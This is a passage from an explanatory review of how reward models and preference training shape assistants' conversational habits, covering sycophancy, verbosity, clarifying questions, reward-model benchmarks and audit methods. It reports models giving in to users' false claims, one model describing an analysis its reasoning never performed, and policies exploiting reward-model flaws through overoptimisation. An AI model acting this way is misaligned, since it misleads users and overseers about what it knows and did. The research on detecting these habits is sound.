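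A low average can also hide particular weaknesses. When users pushed Opus 5 to accept something it had the knowledge to reject, it gave in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, though less often than Anthropic's other recent models. It was also slightly more condescending than the comparison models. Training a model to disagree more might make it condescending, but the card reports no test of this.

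Overconfidence also remains a problem. Anthropic used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest concern was that the model stated answers more confidently than its reasoning justified. In one episode, its private reasoning treated the answer to a visual puzzle as a guess, but its reply described an analysis it had never performed. Most such cases were in mathematics, so the incentive may have come from rewards for correct answers rather than from human preferences.

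### Length and needless questions

Developers report less about length and questions than about sycophancy. The best figures on length come from health questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its health benchmarks can reward long answers, which have more chances to meet the grader's criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. The adjustment for every 500 characters is 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions.

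| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: average length (characters) | 2,313 | 1,764 | 1,760 |
| HealthBench: unadjusted score | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench: adjusted score | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Professional: average length (characters) | 3,818 | 3,228 | 3,185 |
| Professional: unadjusted score | 57.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Professional: adjusted score | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

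Astra's answers were 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's on HealthBench and 17% shorter on the clinicians' questions. Nearly all of that shortening had already happened in GPT-5.6 Sol. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scores 1.5 points higher than Astra before adjusting for length and 1.8 points lower after. A developer who selected models by the unadjusted score could end up favouring longer answers, as reward models did in 2023.

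These figures cover only health questions and OpenAI's models. Anthropic found that Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, so the trend towards shorter answers isn't universal.

The evidence on assistants' follow-up questions is mostly promotional. OpenAI said at the May 2026 launch of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast model, that the model was less verbose and asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has headings for disallowed content, images and mental health conversations, but none for verbosity or follow-up questions. A later update brought "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", according to release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*.

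Assistants could improve by asking fewer unnecessary questions, even if they ask too few clarifying ones. Many end a complete answer with a question offering to do something else, which doesn't check what the user meant. To show that a model asks better questions, a developer would need to report how often it asks them when a request is ambiguous and when it is clear.

### What people do when an assistant misunderstands

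Logs of real conversations can show what happens after an unhelpful reply. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied two collections of conversations with assistants built on OpenAI's models. One was WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, and the other came from Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant. The researchers compared both with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. After filtering, there were about 55,000 conversations from WildChat, 13,000 from Bing Chat and 490 from MultiWOZ.

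GPT-4o-mini gave each message one label, such as clarification, follow-up, repair (correcting a misunderstanding, as in "I meant JavaScript, not Python") or reformulation (putting the same request in other words). An over-response is a reply that includes more than the user reasonably asked for.

| Share of turns | With a language model | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs or reformulates | 23% | 7% |
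| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant over-responds | 45% | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in this comparison were the models' own users. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of turns, so these data don't show that the models asked for clarification less often than people in the same role.

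Users made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the language models did, but a request such as "Can you make it longer?" is normal from a user but odd from an assistant. When the assistants were human, users still made 1.7 times as many as the assistants did. The difference between the two ratios suggests that the models followed up unusually rarely, although Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the tasks make direct comparisons difficult.

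The clearest difference between the two kinds of assistant is that the language models over-responded nine times as often as people did. This fits the laboratory evidence that preference optimisation could make replies longer. Differences in tasks may explain part of the gap, since a request for an essay leaves more room for extra material than a request to book a table.

GPT-4o-mini's labels are also imperfect. Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand, and the model's average F1 against their labels was 0.75. For clarifications it was 0.67, based on only seven examples, so the 2% figures are rough.

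Some WildChat users gave up on a conversation and started again. Among users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repairing or rephrasing a request from the previous half hour. The logs can't show how many others gave up without trying again, or didn't notice that the assistant had answered the wrong question.

### Whether early failures cause later ones

Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble later. In WildChat, users had a 12% chance of having to repair or reformulate at the start of a conversation, and a 30% chance if they had done so in the previous turn. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Successful turns also tended to follow one another.

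Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding, but the pattern could arise without one failure causing the next, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose that 80% of conversations have a 5% chance of a repair at every turn and the other 20% have a 40% chance. The overall rate is 12%. After one repair, the chance of another is 28%, because most repairs occur in the harder conversations. This is close to the observed pattern, even though an early failure in this example has no effect on later turns.

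A good clarifying question at the start could prevent several problems if early misunderstandings cause later ones, but it may only delay the failure if the task is too hard for the model. An experiment that randomly assigned assistants to ask or answer first on the same kinds of request could distinguish these two cases.

### A benchmark made from the logs

The researchers also tried to predict trouble from the user's request alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat to forecast the user's next move, and it scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is modest, but some requests seem likely to cause difficulty whatever the reply.

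The RIFTS benchmark contains 1,740 requests, drawn from the model's most confident correct forecasts. On this benchmark, the assistant should ask a follow-up question if the user is likely to build on the answer, and a clarifying question if the user is likely to correct a misunderstanding or need clarification. Otherwise, it should just answer.

The seven models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy. They were right on 96% of requests that needed no question and on about 2% of the rest. Shaikh and colleagues note that random choice would score 33%. A more informative comparison is a model that never asks questions, which is almost exactly how the tested models behaved. Such a model would score 24%, the share of test requests that need no question.

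When the forecaster chose which requests should come with an instruction to ask a question, Llama 3.1 8B reached 54%. The same forecasting method had selected the test requests, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. RIFTS measures whether a model asks a question when earlier users ran into difficulty, but not whether the question helps. It also gives no credit for a good direct answer, though many people who ask "What causes tailbone pain?", one of its ambiguous requests, would be satisfied with a short list of common causes.

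All the models in this test date from early 2025 or before, though the newer clarification benchmarks suggest that some of the problem remains.

### Why logs cannot identify the cause

Every assistant in the WildChat and Bing Chat logs had already been through preference optimisation. With no supervised baseline for comparison, a high rate of over-responding could have begun in supervised fine-tuning or earlier. Users and their requests also differ between products, so a difference between two sets of logs may not be an effect of training.

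Product design also affects how an assistant converses. Shaikh and colleagues did not have Bing Chat's system prompts, which may have told the model how long its answers should be or when to ask a question. Designers also decide whether an assistant searches the web, what it remembers and how many messages a user may send. If users have a daily limit, for example, a direct answer may serve them better than a question, because replying uses up a message.

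During the GPT-4o incident, ChatGPT's behaviour improved when OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, before the company had replaced the model. Someone comparing logs from Saturday and early Monday would have found less sycophancy, even though the model's training had not changed.

A developer could separate these influences by randomly assigning users to the supervised or preference-optimised version of the same model, with the same system prompt and interface. Differences in how often people rephrased, started again or left satisfied would measure the effect of preference optimisation on real conversations.

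## Reward-model accuracy tests and what they predict

Before an assistant has users, and so before there are logs or incident reports to check, developers can look for bad habits by measuring the reward model's accuracy. This is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the reply known to be better above the other. Random guessing would give 50%. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy is still the main measure of reward models, partly because it requires only labelled replies and not the true value of each one.

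### How a high score can hide a bad habit

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, and in 20 of them the better reply is a clarifying question and the worse one is a hasty answer. Reward model A gets 930 of the other 980 pairs right but only four of the 20, so its accuracy is 93.4%. Reward model B gets 900 of the 980 and 16 of the 20 right, for an accuracy of 91.6%. A developer who compares only the totals will choose A, which scores the hasty answer higher in 16 of the 20 pairs. Training on A could make the assistant ask fewer clarifying questions.

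Reporting the 20 pairs separately would expose the problem, but 20 is a small sample. A reward model with no preference would usually get between 6 and 14 right, so the test could easily miss a moderate bias.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between two scores. It counts the same error whether a question scores 0.01 units below a hasty answer or a full unit below. With RLHF at β = 1, the smaller gap barely changes how often the assistant asks, but the larger one reduces a 12% rate of asking to 4.8%.

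### From RewardBench to RM-Bench

Developers used to test reward models mainly on comparisons held back from preference datasets, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to about 60–70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 2,985 pairs of replies in which people had verified which was better. Many of the chat pairs compare a strong model's reply with a weak model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. In some of the harder ones, the worse reply is polished but answers a slightly different request. Other pairs contrast working code with buggy code, or a refusal with dangerous instructions.

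The best reward model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on hard chat. None of the subsets in the four main sections targets clarifying questions or agreement with a user's mistake. Small subsets also have little effect on the overall score. A reward model could misjudge all 37 of the hardest pairs from MT Bench, one of the chat sources, and lose only 1.8 points overall.

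If strong models write most of the better replies in a test, a reward model can score well just by recognising their style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses GPT-4o to write both replies in most pairs, and often only a subtle error separates them. In one example, the correct reply says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct reply 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong reply.

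RM-Bench has three versions of each right and wrong reply: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is classed as easy when the right reply has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the wrong reply is more elaborate. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

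| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same in the first three columns. Skywork had the highest average of nearly 40 models, yet did worse than guessing when the wrong reply looked more impressive. SOLAR instead favoured plainer replies. The average therefore hides a preference for style, even in a test designed to measure it, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy is more useful to developers who want to avoid long-winded assistants.

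The same test works for DPO, using the policy's implicit reward. Liu and colleagues found that implicit rewards were two to five points more accurate than separate reward models on four preference datasets. The test helps developers diagnose a bad habit, but only after they have trained the policy.

### RewardBench 2 and MRMBench

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving most prompts one right reply and three wrong ones. The reward model has to score the right reply above all three, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. A model that scored the right reply above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pick the right reply only 73% of the time. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench.

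About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unused messages that people sent to chat assistants. The method of finding wrong replies depended on the subject. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a reply was accurate. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked the reply. To get replies that miss the point, Malik and colleagues had models answer a slightly altered version of the prompt.

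One group of 102 prompts is relevant to loss of variety. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven right answers, and a reward model that strongly favours "red" could train an assistant to give that answer every time. The prompts test whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This is the closest these benchmarks come to testing directly for a conversational side effect, though the answers are much simpler than a story or a piece of advice.

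An eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest RewardBench 2 score in the paper, 84.1. It scored 98.4% on rejecting replies that miss the point but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Africa and Mani used a reward model from the same family to select training replies from models they had made sycophantic, and the models became more sycophantic. It therefore seems that a reward model can score high on RewardBench 2 and still favour agreement, at least in that setting.

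Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, test what a reward model's internal representation of a reply contains. Their benchmark, MRMBench, does not use pairs of replies. They keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier on the representation to predict labels for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An easy version has two labels per quality and a hard version has three. Among the models they list, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the best average score on both versions, with 79.6% on the easy one and 67.0% on the hard one.

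Two unrelated reward models both scored exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity in the easy version, as would happen if their classifiers always gave the more common label. More importantly, a classifier that can detect verbosity doesn't show whether the reward model rewards it, so a model that rewards long replies could get the same verbosity score as one that penalises them.

Newer reward models may have beaten the top scores in these papers, but researchers still use the tests. *AdaJudge* (2026) used RM-Bench, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used RewardBench 2 except for the questions with several right answers.

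### Whether accuracy predicts the trained assistant

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to train policies with different reward models and see which turn out best. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) did this with nine reward models. Each one scored 16 replies by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring reply, marked as preferred, with a reply from a random place in the ranking, marked as rejected. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the same Llama model on each reward model's pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

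The best of the nine policies scored 1216 on the site's rating scale and the starting model scored 1178, which means the policy would win about 55% of comparisons against the starting model. Four policies scored slightly below the starting model, though by less than the margin of error. The researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so a good score there did not guarantee that training would help.

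Accuracy on pairs from earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted these results better than the other measures. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

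Nine policies are too few to establish how well reward-model accuracy predicts users' ratings. The reward models were all strong on RewardBench, which left little variation for its scores to explain. The researchers also compared many combinations of measure and category, and the strongest of many correlations tends to overstate the real relationship. The accuracy test and the final ratings both used votes from the same site, so both reflect its users' tastes. If those users like long answers, a reward model that favours length can do well on both. The correlation fell slightly when the researchers adjusted the ratings for style. The experiment therefore supports accuracy as a predictor of approval, but approval can rise along with a side effect such as longer answers.

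In a best-of-N experiment by Malik and colleagues, 113 reward models each chose among 16 replies from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B. Average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, coding, factual recall and following instructions. This is strong evidence that accuracy helps in choosing a reward model for best-of-N on such tasks. It provides little information about clarifying questions or sycophancy, which those benchmarks don't measure.

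The results for PPO were less clear. The researchers trained the same supervised model with 17 reward models. Low scores on RewardBench 2 somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse ones. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tülu model, although both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

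Other PPO results vary:

- Liu and colleagues describe RM-Bench as strongly correlated with policy performance, but the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07). The p-value fits 12 data points, three kinds of task for each of four reward models, so the points were not independent. RewardBench's correlation was 0.21.
- Wang and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between MRMBench scores and policies' win rates for all six qualities. Their ten reward models differed only in the amount of training data and in which of two Llama models they started from, so more data may have improved everything at once.
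- *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Other models judged the policies, so this result also depends on how reliable those judges were.

Taken together, this evidence supports using accuracy to rule out poor reward models for PPO, but not to rank the good ones.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

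In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why accuracy matters more for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Methods such as PPO also use the size of the differences between scores. If all the replies a policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, training does little to move the policy towards any of them, even if their order is perfect.

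They measure this separation by the reward variance:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(reply 1) − r(reply 2))²

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores, raised to the power −1/3, where the variance is taken across the current policy's replies to the same prompt. If this variance falls by a factor of 1,000 and the other quantities in the bound stay fixed, the minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

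For example, suppose the reweighting formula is applied with β = 1 to a policy that gives a good and a bad reply equally often. One reward model always scores the good reply higher, but only by 0.01 units, so good replies rise from 50% to 50.2%. Another ranks the replies correctly for 80% of prompts and wrongly for the rest, always with a difference of 1 unit, and good replies rise to 64%. Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would help here, but not if that model already made large distinctions between replies that the policy almost never gives.

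Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and other models' replies from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model that kept ArmoRM's ranking but reduced the differences between its scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
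|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. The negative correlation is probably partly due to the perfectly accurate model, which was artificial and had the lowest variance. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

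High variance does not guarantee a good reward model either. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was too inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so a single leaderboard cannot identify the right choice for every developer.

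The same reasoning applies to conversational habits. If a reward model scores questions and direct answers very differently in the policy's own replies, training can quickly change how often the policy asks questions, for better or worse. A benchmark of other models' replies could miss that difference. In the table, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 76% accurate on other models' replies but 59% accurate on the replies it would score in training.

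### Why a passing score can expire

As training continues, the policy's replies become less like those used to test the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained others on its labels, and then optimised policies against those. The trained reward models' scores kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. This effect, in which optimising for a proxy past some point makes the replies worse, is called reward overoptimisation.

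An invented example shows how a reward model can have nearly perfect accuracy before such a fall. Suppose that 20% of a model's replies are good, 79% are ordinary failures, and 1% are failures that exploit a flaw in the reward model. The reward model correctly scores good replies above ordinary failures but scores the exploits highest. The table shows what best-of-N returns and how accurately the reward model ranks pairs of one good and one failed reply drawn from those results.

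| N | Good replies | Accuracy on the returned replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 57% | 91% |
| 16 | 83% | 13% |
| 64 | 53% | 0% |
| 256 | 8% | 0% |

This reward model would score 98.8% accuracy on the starting model's replies, and moderate selection would help. But selection removes the ordinary failures the reward model can recognise and leaves those it can't. In this example, accuracy on fresh replies falls sharply while quality is still near its peak, so repeating the test would give an early warning.

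Later experiments found the same problem in practice. When Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 attempts at programming problems, many of the models began to choose worse programs as the number of attempts grew. Razin and colleagues found that the true reward could level off and then fall in long training runs, especially when the reward model had high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own replies. Accuracy still offers some protection, since policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true reward with less divergence from the starting policy.

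*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that reward-model errors affect training in different ways, so accuracy and similar measures are wrong to count every departure from the true reward as harmful. For instance, an error in scoring a reply that the policy never gives may not matter until training makes that reply more likely.

Wang and colleagues tried to identify unreliable scores during training. They clustered the reward model's representations of labelled replies, then excluded from PPO any new reply that was far from every cluster. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% for ordinary PPO and 54% when the same number of replies was excluded at random. The win rates come from a single run, but the advantage over random exclusion suggests that the method found replies whose scores were less useful.

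### What a passing score justifies

A good accuracy score is a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-N if the test resembles the task. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. Developers can then measure accuracy and reward variance on their policy's replies, and repeat both measurements as training changes those replies.

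Accuracy on a set of test pairs doesn't show that a reward model is neutral about a habit those pairs don't contain. To find out whether the model penalises clarifying questions, a developer has to compare its scores for replies with and without one, checking both how often the reply with the question scores higher and how large the difference is.

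## Testing which conversational habits a reward model favours

Comparing a reward model's scores for replies with and without a habit works for any habit that people can recognise in a single reply.

### The procedure, with clarifying questions as the example

1. Define the habit so that two people would label the same replies alike. "Asks a question" is too broad, because it includes closing offers of more help. "Asks for information that would change the answer" is better.
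2. Choose some prompts where the habit would help and some where it wouldn't.
3. For each prompt, produce several replies that have the habit and several that lack it.
4. Score every reply with the reward model and calculate the reward gap for each prompt.
5. Sample replies from the supervised model, apply best-of-N at several values of N, and count how often the habit appears. N = 1 gives the supervised baseline.
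6. Compare these rates with the human base rate on the same prompts.

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks the assistant to shorten a report for Monday's meeting, without saying whether it will be a handout or a talk.

| Reply | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which the user wants | 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Shortens the report immediately | 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 | 1.8 |

The reward gap is −0.6. If the supervised model asks a question 12% of the time and these scores are typical of its replies, RLHF at β = 1 should reduce this to 7% under the reweighting formula. Best-of-4 would return a question 2% of the time.

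Four replies of each kind are too few for a reliable test. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap between the two mean scores is 0.71 with four replies of each kind and 0.18 with 64. The size of the gap also means little without the spread of scores, since one reward model's scores may range over two units and another's over twenty.

Suppose that the developer repeats the test on 200 ambiguous requests and 200 clear ones, then trains the policy to check the prediction:

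| | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward gap for asking | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Human base rate | 20% | 2% |
| Supervised baseline | 12% | 3% |
| Best-of-4 | 3% | 1% |
| After preference optimisation | 4% | 1% |

Best-of-4 predicted the direction of the change before training. The fall in questions is welcome on clear requests, but on ambiguous ones it takes the model further from what people do. The most useful result is that the gaps for clear and ambiguous requests are nearly equal. If the reward model distinguished necessary questions from unnecessary ones, the gap would be higher on ambiguous requests, so it seems to penalise questions whether or not they would help.

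The developer can get the replies for step 3 in several ways. Sampling from the supervised model gives the replies that optimisation will reweight, but it is slow for rare habits. To collect 12 questions, the developer needs about 100 samples if the model asks one in 12% of its replies, but about 2,400 if it asks one in 0.5%. It is quicker to tell a model to show or avoid the habit, or to edit existing replies, but both methods can also change other traits.

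### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues used the quicker method to test for sycophancy. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, in which some users suggest an answer to a factual question, and others dispute the assistant's first answer and ask if it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user's view and 64 after being told to correct mistakes. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 replies.

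All three reward models gave agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when users disputed an answer than when they suggested one.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the sign of the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They grouped the prompts by sign, generated replies with a different, supervised model, and selected among them using best-of-N. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the gap favoured it and less common on the rest, as their theorem predicts.

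The test is partly circular, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies. But the replies were new, so the result still shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed replies can carry over to another model's ordinary replies.

They also found that a PPO-trained version of the supervised model agreed with users more often across the full set of prompts. This is weaker support for the prediction, because the PPO-trained model was an existing public one and they don't report that it was trained with any of the reward models they measured. Those reward models also favoured correction on most prompts, so the direction of their preferences alone doesn't predict an overall rise in agreement.

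The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user probably sounds more encouraging than one told to correct mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement was also reasonable on some prompts. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the templates the user suggests the correct answer. If such prompts count towards the total, the share for real misconceptions could be lower.

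### Editing one trait at a time

Comparing edited versions of the same reply keeps more of the text constant. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one of five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The model then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the trait, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Because the same model wrote both, its mannerisms should appear in both.

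For each trait, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. Four public reward models ranked more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness differently from the human majority, but only about 15% of the pairs for list formatting. Both the models and people strongly favoured lists, so an auditor without the human judgements might have mistaken the models' preference for a fault.

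The rate of disagreement can also mislead. If people and a reward model each choose at random, picking the sycophantic version half the time, they disagree on half of the pairs even though neither favours sycophancy. How often each picks the exaggerated version is a better guide to bias. For sycophancy, the reward models' rate was close to people's, but language models acting as judges picked the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This is a concern because, in 2026, AI raters supply many of the comparisons, although the judges tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) are no longer current.

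Bharadwaj and colleagues found that some of the reward models' preferences likely came from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, replies with list formatting won 65.5% of the time against replies without it, and replies with jargon won 54.4% of the time against replies without it.

They then trained reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected response. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often the models and people picked the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the improvement.

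Edited pairs have one main weakness, which is that an edit rarely changes only one trait. In one published example, the longer version of a reply about exercise also mentions jogging, a 30-minute daily minimum and cortisol. This makes it more specific and more technical as well as longer, and any of these traits could explain a difference in score. Like accuracy tests, counts of how often each version wins also ignore how far apart the scores are.

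Clarifying questions are especially hard to test this way, because a reply that asks a question usually leaves out the answer. A developer could score three versions: the answer alone, the answer followed by the question, and the question alone. If these scored 1.8, 1.7 and 1.2 in the invented example, adding the question would lower the score by 0.1, and leaving out the answer would lower it by a further 0.5. The reward model would then be penalising questions themselves only slightly, and the developer could encourage replies that state an assumption and ask the user to confirm it.

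### Telling a bias from chance

An auditor who tests many habits will find some apparent biases by chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem by proposing a statistical test of whether a reward model becomes less reliable when prompts contain typos or replies use a different format.

The researchers start with pairs of replies in which one is known to be better. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the reward model's scores into the probability that the better reply wins. They then alter the pairs, recalculate the probabilities, and record the change for each pair. Finally, they randomly flip the signs of these changes many times to see how large an average drop could arise by chance.

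A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and its effect size (the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops) exceeds a margin the auditor chooses. Suppose the probability falls by an average of two percentage points, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The effect size is 0.1 regardless of the number of pairs, but the drop is one standard error from zero with 100 pairs and ten with 10,000. Requiring both conditions prevents a reward model from failing a large test because of a trivial drop.

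The framework covers ten kinds of alteration. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm on a reward model with no weaknesses. Zang and colleagues therefore limit the expected share of false alarms among the failures they report. They say that the weaknesses this method finds also affect the quality of policies trained on the reward model.

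The test cannot detect a constant bias. If a reward model always scores a clarifying question 0.6 below a direct answer, adding typos to the prompt leaves the difference unchanged and the model passes. But the same statistics would work if the auditor altered the habit itself, for example by replacing a direct answer with a clarifying question.

### Explaining a reward model's scores

An auditor can label existing replies instead of writing new ones, then estimate how much each trait adds to the score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with the HH-RLHF dataset, using GPT-4 Turbo to label the conversations for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two "targets", the features that developers wanted the reward model to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a reward model might learn by accident. A regression then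 estimated how many points each feature added when the prompt and the other labelled features were the same.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a small public reward model, an earlier one trained without HH-RLHF and a later one trained with it. The earlier version serves as a baseline, as a supervised model does for a policy. It scored harmless replies 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the later version scored them 2.09 points higher. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, so training on HH-RLHF weakened this accidental preference without removing it.

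The later version still scored the human-rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had got right. Some of these may not be the reward model's errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Either the human labels in the second group were often wrong, or the models share a standard of helpfulness that differs from people's.

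A rewriting test supported the finding about tone. Revel and colleagues had another model rephrase 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong reply rose by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive in tone and by 13% when the chosen reply became less positive.

Sharma and colleagues had used similar labels to predict human raters' choices, whereas Revel and colleagues predicted a reward model's scores. Running both regressions on the same data and features would show which habits a reward model favours more strongly than human raters do.

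This method finds only the habits on the auditor's list. If confident replies also tend to be eloquent and the list leaves out confidence, some of the effect of confidence will appear in the regression as an effect of eloquence. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model did the labelling.

### Searching for habits nobody has named

An auditor can score every possible reply if replies are only one token long, so there is no need for a list of candidates. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. There were about 128,000 replies for each model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one based on Gemma.

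In one reward model, the highest-scoring tokens included forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The lowest-scoring included "killers" and "Hitler", but also "blacks". Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to certain identity groups, and suggested that this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. An auditor who tested only for length and sycophancy would have missed this. The token rankings also differed greatly between models, even those from the same developer, so an audit of one reward model is weak evidence about another.

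The reward models also overvalued common tokens. This fits the idea that preference optimisation reduces variety by rewarding familiar text, although a bias towards individual common tokens may not extend to whole replies.

The method can't test most conversational habits, such as asking what the user meant or softening a claim, because they take more than one token. Scoring every two-token reply is already impractical, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives more than 16 billion of them. Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find longer sequences with extreme scores, but such a search can't rank every possible reply.

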